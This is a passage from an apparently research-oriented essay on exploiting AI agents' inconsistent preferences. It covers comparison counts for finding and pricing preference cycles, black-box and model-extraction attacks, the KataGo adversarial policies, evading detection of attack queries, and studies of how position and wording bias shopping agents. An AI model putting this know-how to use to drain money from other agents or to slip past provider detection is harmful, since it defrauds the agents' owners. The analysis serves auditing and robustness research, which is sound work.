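Suppose a copy choosing among four apartments prefers A to B and C to D. Merging these two chains takes three more questions, in which the copy chooses A over C, C over B, and B over D. The new chain is A → C → B → D, and the only pair left to ask about is A and D. If the copy chooses D over A, the four apartments form a cycle. Because the copy has already chosen A over B, the exploiter can drop C and use the shorter cycle A → B → D → A.

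Merge sort and insertion sort still produce a valid chain when preferences are cyclic, but heapsort may not, as Wu points out in *On Sorting an Intransitive Total Ordered Set Using Semi-Heap*. Heapsort relies on the option at the top beating everything that remains, so a cycle can lead it to place two options in a row where the second beats the first.

The sort can't reveal a cycle by itself. It always places the winner of each comparison ahead of the loser, so every answer agrees with the final chain. Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *On testing transitivity in online preference learning*, warn that sorting methods return a complete ranking whether or not the preferences contain cycles. They also warn that when there are cycles, the ranking depends heavily on which options the method compares first.

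The exploiter therefore has to test pairs that the sort skipped. If a later option in the chain beats an earlier one, those two and everything between them form a cycle. If no later option beats an earlier one, there are no cycles.

Merging two chains takes at most one fewer comparison than the total number of options in them. For 100 options, which need seven rounds of merging, the total is at most 100 × 7 − 128 + 1 = 573 comparisons. Suppose the agent's preferences contradict the merged order on 1% of the pairs not yet compared.

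| Step, for 100 options | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Sort into a chain | At most 573 |
| Test other pairs until one runs backwards | About 100 on average |
| Shrink the cycle to three options | At most 7 |
| Total | About 680 |

That is 14% of the 4,950 pairs. The number of tests in the middle step depends on luck, but about 300 give an exploiter a 95% chance of finding a backward pair. The last step takes at most seven comparisons because a cycle of 100 options shrinks to at most 51, then 27, 15, 9, 6, 4 and 3. With 1,000 options, there are 499,500 pairs, but the sort takes at most 8,977 comparisons and the shrinking at most 10.

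The exploiter can often do better than testing pairs at random by first testing the 98 pairs of options that are two places apart in the chain. If the agent prefers the lower option in one of these pairs, the two options and the one between them form a cycle. Suppose the only cycle is among three similar apartments, and the agent ranks every other apartment either above all three or below all three. The sort will put the three next to each other, so the exploiter will find the cycle in at most 573 + 98 = 671 comparisons. An exploiter who picked triples at random would have a 1 in 161,700 chance of finding it with each pick.

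Such cycles may be common. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that language models judging pairs of answers contradict themselves more often when the answers are close in quality.

### Cheaper first attempts

Sorting is a thorough way to start, but a knockout competition can be quicker. It produces a champion from 100 options in only 99 comparisons. The exploiter then compares the champion with every option it didn't face in the knockout. According to *Quantum Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (Arora and Kumar, 2026), finding an option that beats all the others, or establishing that none exists, takes 2N − ⌊log₂ N⌋ − 2 comparisons in the worst case, which is 192 for 100 options.

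If some option u beats the champion, the exploiter has found a cycle. The option that knocked out u lost to another in a later round, and so on up to the champion, so a chain of preferences runs from the champion down to u, and u's win over the champion closes it. With seven rounds, this cycle has at most eight options, and three more comparisons shrink it to three. The total is at most 195 comparisons.

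If the champion beats every other option, any cycles are among the remaining options. An agent that already holds the champion would refuse to pay for any swap, so an exploiter should check what the agent holds. If no option beats all the others, the exploiter can lead the agent into a cycle from any starting option through swaps the agent prefers.

The exploiter can also take a small group of options and ask about every pair in it. If 1% of pairs run backwards and are scattered at random, about 1% of triples are cycles. Testing 100 separate triples takes 300 comparisons and has a 63% chance of finding a cycle. The same number of comparisons can instead cover every pair among 25 options, which form 2,300 triples, and this has about a 94% chance of finding one.

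These 300 questions don't depend on each other's answers, so the exploiter can submit them in one discounted batch. A merge sort could need up to 194 batches in a row, because most of its questions depend on earlier answers.

A single ranking of all 25 options can't reveal a cycle, because a ranking can't contain one. It would take only one query, and *BlitzRank* (2026) notes that comparing several options at once reveals the result for every pair among them. But the exploiter needs answers that can conflict, which come only from separate questions or from separate rankings that share some options.

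Once the exploiter has every answer for a group, it can count the cycles from each option's number of wins. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so adding up that number for all the options gives the number of triples without a cycle. The remaining triples are cycles. In the apartment example, A and C have two wins each and B and D have one, so two of the four triples have no cycle. The other two are the cycles A → B → D → A and A → C → D → A.

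Pokharel and colleagues asked three small open-weight models to prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. The proportion of triples that were cycles stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew into the hundreds, so an exploiter could estimate it by comparing every pair in a group of 30, which takes 435 comparisons. If a model had one underlying ranking and made mistakes only between cases of similar value, the proportion would fall quickly as cases were added, because most triples would contain cases that are easy to tell apart.

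However, they presented each pair in a random order and based each arrow on one answer. A model that often picks the first option would produce cycles at a steady rate no matter how different the options were.

In another study, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), cycles were common enough to find by testing random triples. When three models judged long answers, between 4.7% and 15.3% of tests produced a cycle, so finding one would take about 7 to 21 triples on average.

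### Ruling cycles out

An auditor needs far more queries to show that an agent has no cycles than an exploiter needs to find one. Suppose every answer so far fits a single ranking of the 100 options, but the auditor hasn't asked about two options that aren't adjacent in that ranking. If the agent prefers the lower-ranked one, the two form a cycle with any option ranked between them. The auditor therefore has to ask about every non-adjacent pair.

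The auditor can skip some pairs of neighbours in the ranking, because reversing one such pair only swaps their places. But if the auditor skips both (x₁, x₂) and (x₂, x₃), the agent could prefer x₂ to x₁ and x₃ to x₂, which would form a cycle because it prefers x₁ to x₃. So no two skipped pairs can share an option, and the auditor can skip at most 50 pairs and must ask about at least 4,900. Yuster (2023) remarks in *Finding and counting small tournaments in large tournaments* that checking a tournament for cycles requires reading the entire input, which is true apart from these few pairs.

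Identifying every option in the agent's top cycle, the smallest group whose members all beat everything outside it, takes a similar number of comparisons. *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions* (2016) proves that this number grows with the square of the number of options. The proof uses a hypothetical opponent who chooses answers that keep the result undecided for as long as possible.

A random sample can support the weaker claim that cycles are rare. If an auditor tests 300 random triples and finds no cycle, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all triples are cycles. This takes at most 900 comparisons, however many options there are. But an exploiter needs only one cycle, and with 100 options there could still be up to about 1,600.

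Another measure of inconsistency is the smallest number of arrows that would have to be reversed to remove every cycle. Each arrow belongs to at most 98 triples, so if 3% of triples are cycles, removing them all takes at least 50 reversals, or 1% of the arrows.

The converse, that many bad arrows imply many cycles of three, is harder to prove. Fox and Sudakov (2008), in *Unavoidable patterns*, proved that if removing all cycles from a tournament of n options requires reversing at least εn² arrows, the tournament has at least cε²n³ cycles of three, where c is a fixed positive constant. This result, known as a removal lemma, means that the number of random triples an auditor has to test depends on ε but not on n.

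The guarantee is too weak to help with 100 options, though. Fox and Sudakov also proved that reversing at most 27√(nt) arrows makes a tournament with t cycles of three consistent. If making an agent consistent required reversing 1,000 of its 4,950 arrows, this formula would guarantee only 14 cycles, or one in every 11,550 triples. An auditor relying on that figure would do better to ask about every pair. The true number of cycles would probably be much higher, since Fox and Sudakov made no serious attempt to find the best constant.

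These results also assume that the agent always chooses. If it refuses to compare some options, a cycle of four may not contain a cycle of three, because there may be no arrows across the middle. An exploiter could still use the cycle of four, but an auditor testing only triples would miss it. *The Removal Lemma for Tournaments* (Fox, Gishboliner and colleagues, 2017) notes that when arrows can be missing, cycles of three can be much rarer than Fox and Sudakov's formula allows, even though many arrows would have to change to remove them all.

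### Separating cycles from noise

If a copy chose by tossing a coin, a quarter of all triples would be cycles on average, because two of the eight equally likely sets of answers for three pairs are cycles. This is close to the maximum for a large tournament, which is 25.8% with 100 options according to the formulas that Pokharel and colleagues use.

The exploiter therefore has to repeat questions to find out which arrows are reliable. If a copy makes its usual choice with probability p and its answers are independent, the chance that at least half of n answers go the other way is at most

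e^(−2n(p − ½)²).

The table shows how many repeats are enough to keep this below 0.001.

| How often the copy makes its usual choice | Repeats |
|---|---|
| 90% | 22 |
| 70% | 87 |
| 60% | 346 |
| 55% | 1,382 |

This formula overestimates the number of repeats needed. An exact calculation gives 9 for the 90% preference and fewer than 60 for the 70% one. The pattern in the table still holds, though, and halving the gap between p and 50% multiplies the number of repeats by about four.

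An exploiter can avoid most of these repeats by asking each comparison once during the search, then confirming only the three arrows in the final cycle. At 87 repeats per arrow, the confirmation takes 261 queries. Repeating all 680 comparisons in the search 87 times would take about 59,000.

Relying on single answers produces false alarms. Suppose 1% of pairs are actually backward, and one answer in ten goes against the copy's usual choice. For every truly backward pair the exploiter finds, about eleven others will look backward by chance. Repeating the question a few times for each suspicious pair will expose most of these false alarms.

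An auditor can't take this shortcut, because every arrow matters. Confirming 4,900 arrows at 87 repeats each takes about 426,000 queries, more than Andrews and Sarkar used in their whole study. An error rate of 0.001 per arrow could still leave about five pointing the wrong way. Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that, for any method of testing for cycles in an agent's usual choices, the number of comparisons needed in the worst case rises with the square of the number of options and with the inverse square of the smallest gap from 50%.

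Noise in a model's choices may also have a structure that matters to the exploiter. If a model has one ranking with random errors around it, and usually chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this rule on seven open-weight models. In each of four tasks, including jokes and moral dilemmas, the models compared every pair of 50 items in both orders and four wordings. In nearly every case, the violations were too large for any single ranking with this kind of noise to explain.

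In the moral task, the models chose which person a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred hitting the old woman to hitting the athlete. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. One ranking fitted Gemma 4 31B's moral choices, while fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's took nearly five.

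If a model does switch between rankings, an exploiter has to be careful about when to make the trades. Suppose it uses one of these three with equal probability in each session:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

Suppose a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time across many sessions. Repeating the questions will confirm this cycle. But if the model keeps one ranking throughout each session, it will never accept all three swaps in one session. An exploiter who offers each swap in a new session, and repeats it in another after a refusal, will complete the cycle in 4.5 offers on average. Anyone assessing a claimed money pump therefore needs to know whether the copies accepted the trades in one session or in several.

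### Charging for each swap

After finding a cycle, the exploiter still needs to learn how much the agent will pay for each swap. It can find the highest fee for each by bisection, as with the price of a ticket, which takes 21 offers for a cycle of three. If the agent will pay 12 cents to swap C for B, 5 cents to swap B for A, and 3 cents to swap A for C, the exploiter collects 20 cents per loop.

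A money pump can include swaps that the agent must be paid to make. Suppose an agent will pay 5 cents to swap A for B and 3 cents to swap B for C, and will swap C for A if someone pays it 2 cents. Without fees, it prefers C to B, B to A, and C to A, so its preferences contain no cycle. But each loop costs it 6 cents, because it pays 8 cents to get from A to C and accepts 2 cents to go back. An auditor who checked all 4,950 pairs without fees would miss this money pump. To rule it out, the auditor would also have to check that the agent's prices for swaps are consistent with each other.

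Charging less than the highest fee is usually better, because an agent close to its limit may refuse as often as it accepts. If the agent accepts each of three swaps 95% of the time at a low fee, it will complete the loop without a refusal 86% of the time. If it accepts each swap only 50% of the time, that falls to 12.5%. The exploiter can use the 261 confirmation queries to test the three swaps at the fees it intends to charge.

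The sort-based search, the pricing and the confirmation together take about 960 queries. If each query costs as much as in Andrews and Sarkar's map, the total is about $50 on Claude Fable 5.2 and 80 cents on GPT-OSS-120B. A loop that earns 20 cents per round would recover that in 250 rounds on Claude Fable 5.2 and 4 on GPT-OSS-120B. The true costs are probably lower, because the map's queries included sixty days of stock returns, which a question about two apartments doesn't need.

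An exploiter may earn nothing from some cycles. *Intransitive Preferences You Can’t Pump*, a forum post, points out that an agent can prefer A to B without preferring A to B plus even the smallest possible payment. Such an agent would trade around the cycle for free as many times as the exploiter liked, but it would never pay.

One way to charge less than a cent is to use a lottery in which the agent pays $1 only if an unlikely event happens. A commenter suggested buying a cheap lottery ticket and having the agent pay if it wins. The author answered that only the agent's own preferences determine whether a one-in-a-billion chance is small enough, and that there is a practical limit to how small a probability anyone can produce. An agent might also refuse any chance of paying, however small. The author concedes that this probably makes no practical difference, because such an agent behaves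 almost exactly like one that is indifferent between the three options, and says more generally that an agent can violate any axioms, but only when doing so doesn't matter.

For an exploiter, the smallest fee worth charging is much larger than a one-in-a-billion chance of a dollar. At a hundredth of a cent per swap, the exploiter would need 500,000 swaps to recover $50. If the options come in quantities, the exploiter could offer to swap 1,000 units at once for 10 cents, but would first have to use copies to check that the cycle still exists at that size.

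## Query budgets in black-box attacks on machine-learning models

Security researchers have long studied black-box attacks on machine-learning models, a problem close to preference mapping. The attacker can submit any input but sees only the output, and has to find inputs that the model gets wrong. Queries take time and money, so researchers compare attacks by how many queries they need. In the case most like an exploiter's, researchers trained against a copy of the Go program KataGo and then used what they had found to beat the full program.

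### Following a classifier's decision boundary

An image classifier gives each picture a label, such as "cat". An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate how to alter the pixels so that the label changes but a person sees no difference. An attacker who sees only the label gets much less information, because most small changes to a picture don't change its label. The informative pictures are near the decision boundary, where the label switches.

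*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which moves along the classifier's decision boundary. To disguise a picture of a cat, it starts from an image of random noise that the classifier doesn't label "cat". At each step, it makes a small random change that keeps this image equally far from the cat picture, then moves it slightly closer. If the classifier still doesn't answer "cat", the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise it goes back to the previous image and tries another change.

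The Boundary Attack's final changes to pictures were about as small as those from attacks that used the model's weights, but it needed an average of 1.2 million queries per picture on ResNet-50, a standard classifier. DeepFool, which uses the weights, ran the network forwards about 7 times and backwards 37 times. An attacker who only wants a change too small to notice can stop much earlier. In one example, about 10,000 queries produced a picture that people would recognise as a cat and the classifier still labelled a Dalmatian.

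The Boundary Attack learns nothing from a failed step except to go back. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) presented in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses the failures too. It repeats three steps:

1. Bisect between the original picture and a misclassified one to find the boundary, much as an exploiter bisects to find a price.
2. Make at least 100 small random changes to the picture at the boundary, and ask the classifier about each.
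3. Use the answers to estimate which direction leads away from the boundary on the misclassified side, and move that way.

If u₁ to u_B are the random changes, the basic estimate of the direction is

(φ₁u₁ + … + φ_B u_B)/B,

where φ is 1 for a change that gives a misclassified picture and −1 for one that doesn't. The irrelevant parts of the random changes tend to cancel out, leaving the part that affects the label.

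The table shows the median size of the change after a given number of queries, for 100 photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier. A smaller change is better for the attacker.

| Queries | Boundary Attack, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, any wrong label | HopSkipJump, one chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

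HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000. Forcing a particular wrong label was much harder than forcing any wrong label. Similarly, an exploiter may find it much harder to find a preference cycle that includes the option the agent already holds than to find any cycle.

Attackers can reduce the number of queries further if they have the weights of similar models. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, used two such models to suggest directions, then corrected the suggestions with queries to the target. On a different classifier, Inception-v4, their attack needed an average change to the input of 9.91 after 2,000 queries, while HopSkipJump still needed 11.65 after 10,000. The benefit disappeared for attacks that aimed at one chosen label and were allowed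 20,000 queries. A model related to the agent's is a poor guide to profit, but it might still suggest which questions to ask the target first.

Label-only attacks still take thousands of queries. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) report their main results at 5,000 queries, even though they search a compressed version of the image, which has fewer directions to try. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers that an attacker can change. An exploiter looking for a preference cycle among 100 options has only 4,950 pairs to choose from, which helps explain why several hundred queries can be enough.

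### How much one answer can reveal

No attack, however clever, can learn more from an answer than the answer contains. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn this into a minimum number of queries. Suppose the attacker wants to know which of K equally likely possibilities is true, accepts a probability ε of being wrong, and gets I bits of information from each answer. The number of queries must be at least

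((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1)/I.

100 options have 100! possible rankings, or about 2⁵²⁵. A choice between two options reveals at most one bit, so learning the full ranking with a 1% chance of error takes at least 519 comparisons. An exploiter who wants the whole ranking can't do much better than merge sort, which takes at most 573.

Noise sharply raises the minimum number of queries. If a copy makes its usual choice 90% of the time, each answer reveals at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to 977. At 60%, each answer reveals at most 0.03 bits, and the minimum is about 17,850. A probability stated to two decimal places can reveal up to 6.7 bits, but usually reveals less because some values are more likely than others.

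Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler minimum number of queries, log₂(1/ε)/I, but it doesn't hold in every case. If one noise-free answer settles a yes-or-no question, the attacker needs only one query, however small ε is.

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives a similar limit for misclassified images, relating the number of queries to how unpredictable the classifier's boundaries are. With unlimited queries, the attacker would know exactly how the classifier labels every input, and black-box access would be equivalent to having the weights.

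### Rebuilding a model from its answers

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to reproduce all or part of the model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo's final layer for under $200 and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.

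A language model's final layer converts an internal list of h numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but h is much smaller, for example 2,048. Once an attacker has collected h independent lists of scores, every further list is therefore a combination of those. Counting the independent lists gives h, and the same calculation recovers the layer's weights, up to a transformation that it can't determine.

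The paid interfaces didn't supply all the scores, but some returned log-probabilities for the top few tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues could reconstruct the full list of scores by varying those adjustments. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack.

The final layer doesn't reveal what a model prefers, and the only complete networks researchers have recovered are much smaller than language models. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presents a method that recovers all of a network's parameters from labels alone, using a number of queries and a running time that grow only polynomially. But *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) shows that a single neuron that is almost always active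 can block the method, because finding an input that makes it inactive becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the calculation by several orders of magnitude, with tests on small networks such as LeNet-5, which reads handwritten digits. Language models also contain components that these methods can't handle.

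An attacker can instead train a substitute to imitate the target's answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) defines extraction as doing this with a limited number of queries. But more queries don't always produce a better imitation. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), two of four methods produced substitutes that matched the target much less closely with 10,000 queries than with 100.

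Training a substitute to imitate the target is also a risky way to look for incoherence, because the substitute could match the target's general ability while making different mistakes. An exploiter needs the target's own mistakes, so if it can query the target's model, recording the answers directly is safer than training a substitute on them.

### The adversary that beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and it combined a neural network with a search through possible moves. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The researchers call this "gray-box" access, a term that already had more than one meaning.

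The adversary trained by playing against fixed copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It started with random weights and faced early, weak versions of KataGo first, then later ones, and finally versions that searched more before each move.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that did not use search. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing before the result was settled, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

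Repeating the training against the patched program produced an adversary with a different strategy. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics chip, or about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

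The table shows how often the second adversary won. A "visit" is one step of the search a program runs before choosing a move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| Opponent | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|
| Patched KataGo, no search | 100% of 1,048 |
| Patched KataGo, 4,096 visits | 95.7% of 1,052 |
| Original KataGo, 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 |
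| Original KataGo, 1 million visits | 82% of 50 |
| Original KataGo, 10 million visits | 72% of 50 |
| Leela Zero, another Go program | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo, another Go program | 3.5% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary used only 600 visits and lost even to human amateurs.

The low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo understate how widely the weakness was shared, because the adversary expected its opponents to reply as KataGo would. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the strategy unaided. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that ran on a public server and had no connection to the researchers. He also beat Leela Zero. Other people later used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The server bot was in the position of a live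 agent, because its opponent had studied the weakness elsewhere and needed no access to the bot beyond playing it.

The adversary's success depended on the version of the copy, though. It also beat an earlier KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, but did much worse against an even earlier one.

### How KataGo's defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU days, and it won 47% of 400 games against the new version using 4,096 visits.

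In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first was KataGo's continuing defence. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. New adversaries beat all three.

| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Visits by the defended program |
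|---|---|---|
| KataGo's training on ring positions, to December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| The same training, to May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The 91% came from a new attack in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then couldn't legally recapture. That adversary needed only 6% as much computation as the program it beat. Most of the other reliable attacks were variations on the ring.

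The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a fixed attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. The attackers' advantage was that they could train against a copy of each finished defence.

### Detecting the queries

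A label-only attack has to query many nearly identical images, and a provider can look for them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposes storing past queries and checking how similar each new one is to them. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a version that reports an attack if the new query's average distance from the stored ones falls below a threshold. Using several accounts may not help an attacker evade detection, since *AdvQDet* (2024) describes one such detector, Blacklight, as robust to that.

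The threshold is a compromise between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that there are limits to how many attacks such a detector can catch at a given false-alarm rate. Preference mapping would make this compromise harder because some of its queries resemble ordinary use. Asking the same question 87 times looks odd, but a provider might have trouble distinguishing an exploiter who compares 100 apartments in pairs from a property website that does the same.

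*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) criticises attack research for counting all queries equally, whether or not the system flags them as malicious. When a system flags a query, it may block the sender or alert a person, and even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to reveal an attack. A filter has no reason to flag a question about two apartments, so the provider can become suspicious only from the overall pattern of queries.

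A provider cannot limit or detect queries made by someone who has downloaded the weights, because those queries never reach it. KataGo's opponents could play as many practice games as they liked on their own computers, then use only the finished strategy against the bot on the public server. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an adversary is learning to beat it, but these can help only if the adversary learns by playing the live program.

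### Mistakes and contradictions

An image is misclassified by a standard outside the classifier, namely what the picture shows. Attackers usually take this standard for granted. Brendel and colleagues note that their attack only looks for a changed label, and that the new label might make perfect sense to a person. Someone has to look at the picture to know whether the classifier made a mistake, whereas in Go the rules determine who has won.

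A preference cycle is a conflict among an agent's own answers, with no correct label to check them against as there is for a classifier. An agent that prefers apartment A to B, B to C, and C to A may have a good reason for each choice. This makes a cycle easier to verify, since the exploiter doesn't need to know which apartment is best. But finding a cycle takes at least three answers, while one answer can expose a classifier's mistake. The agent must also still hold all of those preferences when it trades.

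The search for a preference cycle also gives less feedback on progress. An attacker using HopSkipJump can measure the shrinking distance between the current image and the original, but learning that an agent prefers A to B does not bring an exploiter measurably closer to a cycle.

The right repair is also less clear for the agent than for the classifier, whose owner can train it to answer "cat". The agent's owner could break the cycle by reversing any one of the three choices, and the cycle doesn't show which one to reverse.

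## Checking whether the map holds for the live agent

A preference map shows how copies answered an exploiter's questions. Even if the live agent runs on the same model, it may answer differently for any of the reasons in the table.

| What can differ | Example | Can the exploiter match it on a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The owner has told the agent to save money | Only by guessing |
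| Wording of the offer | A marketplace rewrites every offer in its own format | Yes, after seeing the format |
| Order of options | The exploiter's apartment appears fourth, not first | Yes, if the order is predictable |
| Tools | The live agent can run code or look up prices | Partly |
| Conversation history | The agent has already priced a related bet | Yes, if the exploiter knows what the agent remembers |
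| Model version | The provider has replaced the model since the mapping | Yes, if the new version is available |
| Randomness | The agent answers the same question differently | No, but repeats show how much the answers vary |
| Signs of a test | The copy is spending play money | Partly, by making the offer look real |

### The shopping-agent experiment

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured several of these effects in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four, using real Amazon listings from eight categories, such as staplers, toothpaste and washing machines. An agent saw a screenshot, was told to choose something that would suit a typical person, and put one product in its basket. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now more than a year old.

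For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products, randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and gave some of them tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". They then gave each product a score U, which adds up the effects of its position, tags, price and other features, and assumed that the chance of choosing product j was

exp(Uⱼ) / (exp(U₁) + … + exp(U₈)).

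The fitted scores imply how often each agent would choose each position on the page if all eight products were identical. With no position effect, every figure in the table would be 12.5%.

| Agent and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5% | 27.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
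| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1% | 8.1% | 20.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3% | 5.8% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

All three favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Their product choices also differed. Claude chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two chose it about 25% of the time.

The scores also imply that, for Claude, a product in the top row could cost 2.13 times as much as the same product in the bottom row and sell equally well. The figure was 1.91 for GPT-4.1 and 1.17 for Gemini. The two larger figures are partly extrapolation, because about 95% of the prices in the experiment were between 0.56 and 1.8 times the original.

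During the study, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row, and its replacement favoured the top row. The most popular office lamp and toilet paper changed, and one fitness watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share.

A model's choices can also change while its name stays the same. When the researchers repeated the main experiment about seven weeks later, Claude and GPT-4.1 had barely changed, but the top row's effect on Gemini's score had nearly doubled, from 0.344 to 0.659. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) lists the risks of many agents updating at once as an open question. Such an update could make an exploiter's map inaccurate for every agent it covers on the same day.

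The owner's instructions had an even larger effect. When the researchers told the agents to ignore position, most of the top-row effect remained. But when they also told the agents that the user was price sensitive, the premiums almost disappeared. The next table, calculated from the fitted scores, shows how much more a product could cost without losing sales if it moved to the top row or gained an "Overall Pick" tag.

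| Agent | Top row, usual instructions | Top row, price-sensitive user | Tag, usual instructions | Tag, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 105% | 11% | 79% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 7% | 64% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −3% | 205% | 4% |

An exploiter who mapped the bare model would greatly overestimate what an agent with this instruction would pay.

The researchers also replaced the screenshot with a text list of the same products. Position still mattered, but Claude now favoured the first item, although it had shown little preference for the top left corner of the page. The tag would raise a 10% chance of Claude choosing a product to 24% on the web page and to 58% in the list. A copy therefore has to receive offers in the same form as the live agent does.

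### Wording and order

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much wording affects a model's recommendations. They showed a model two closely matched products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. They ran 113,472 trials on seven models, with headphones and coffee machines as the products.

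In one test, the descriptions of two products stated the same fact in different words. GPT-4o would recommend headphones that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" over headphones that "1 out of 10 buyers returns" until the first pair cost 22% more. The premium was 7.6% for Claude Sonnet and zero for Llama-3.3-70B. But GPT-4o showed no preference between a statistic written as "25%" and the same statistic written as "1 in 4".

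Rewording the request without changing the product description moved GPT-4o's largest premiums by up to about 8 percentage points. For Jev, the model that returns probabilities instead of text, a claim about strong sales was worth 2.0% when the product details were in ordinary text and 10.8% when the same details were in structured data.

Averaging over both presentation orders can hide a large effect. An expert's recommendation was worth a 25.7% premium to GPT-4o when the recommended product came first and 13.1% when it came second. The combined figure was 19.8%, so an exploiter who charged a 19% premium would usually fail if the recommended product came second. A model that always picks the first option looks indifferent once the orders are combined. Llama-3.1-8B nearly does this, picking the first option about 97% of the time.

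Other information on the page can also change how much price matters. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* tested 17 models in over 80,000 trials and found that price had somewhat less influence when the agent could also compare ratings. A copy that sees only prices may therefore seem more price-sensitive than the live agent is.

Even a model's attitude to risk can depend on wording. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) worked out which percentage each model treated as equivalent to phrases such as "very likely". They then replaced the percentages in 35 choices between lotteries with roughly matching phrases, and sampled each choice 256 times. Most models' general attitude to risk stayed fairly stable, but their apparent sensitivity to losses changed more, especially in smaller models. Some of that change may come from the analysis, because prospect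 theory fitted several models' choices poorly even when the lotteries used numbers.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

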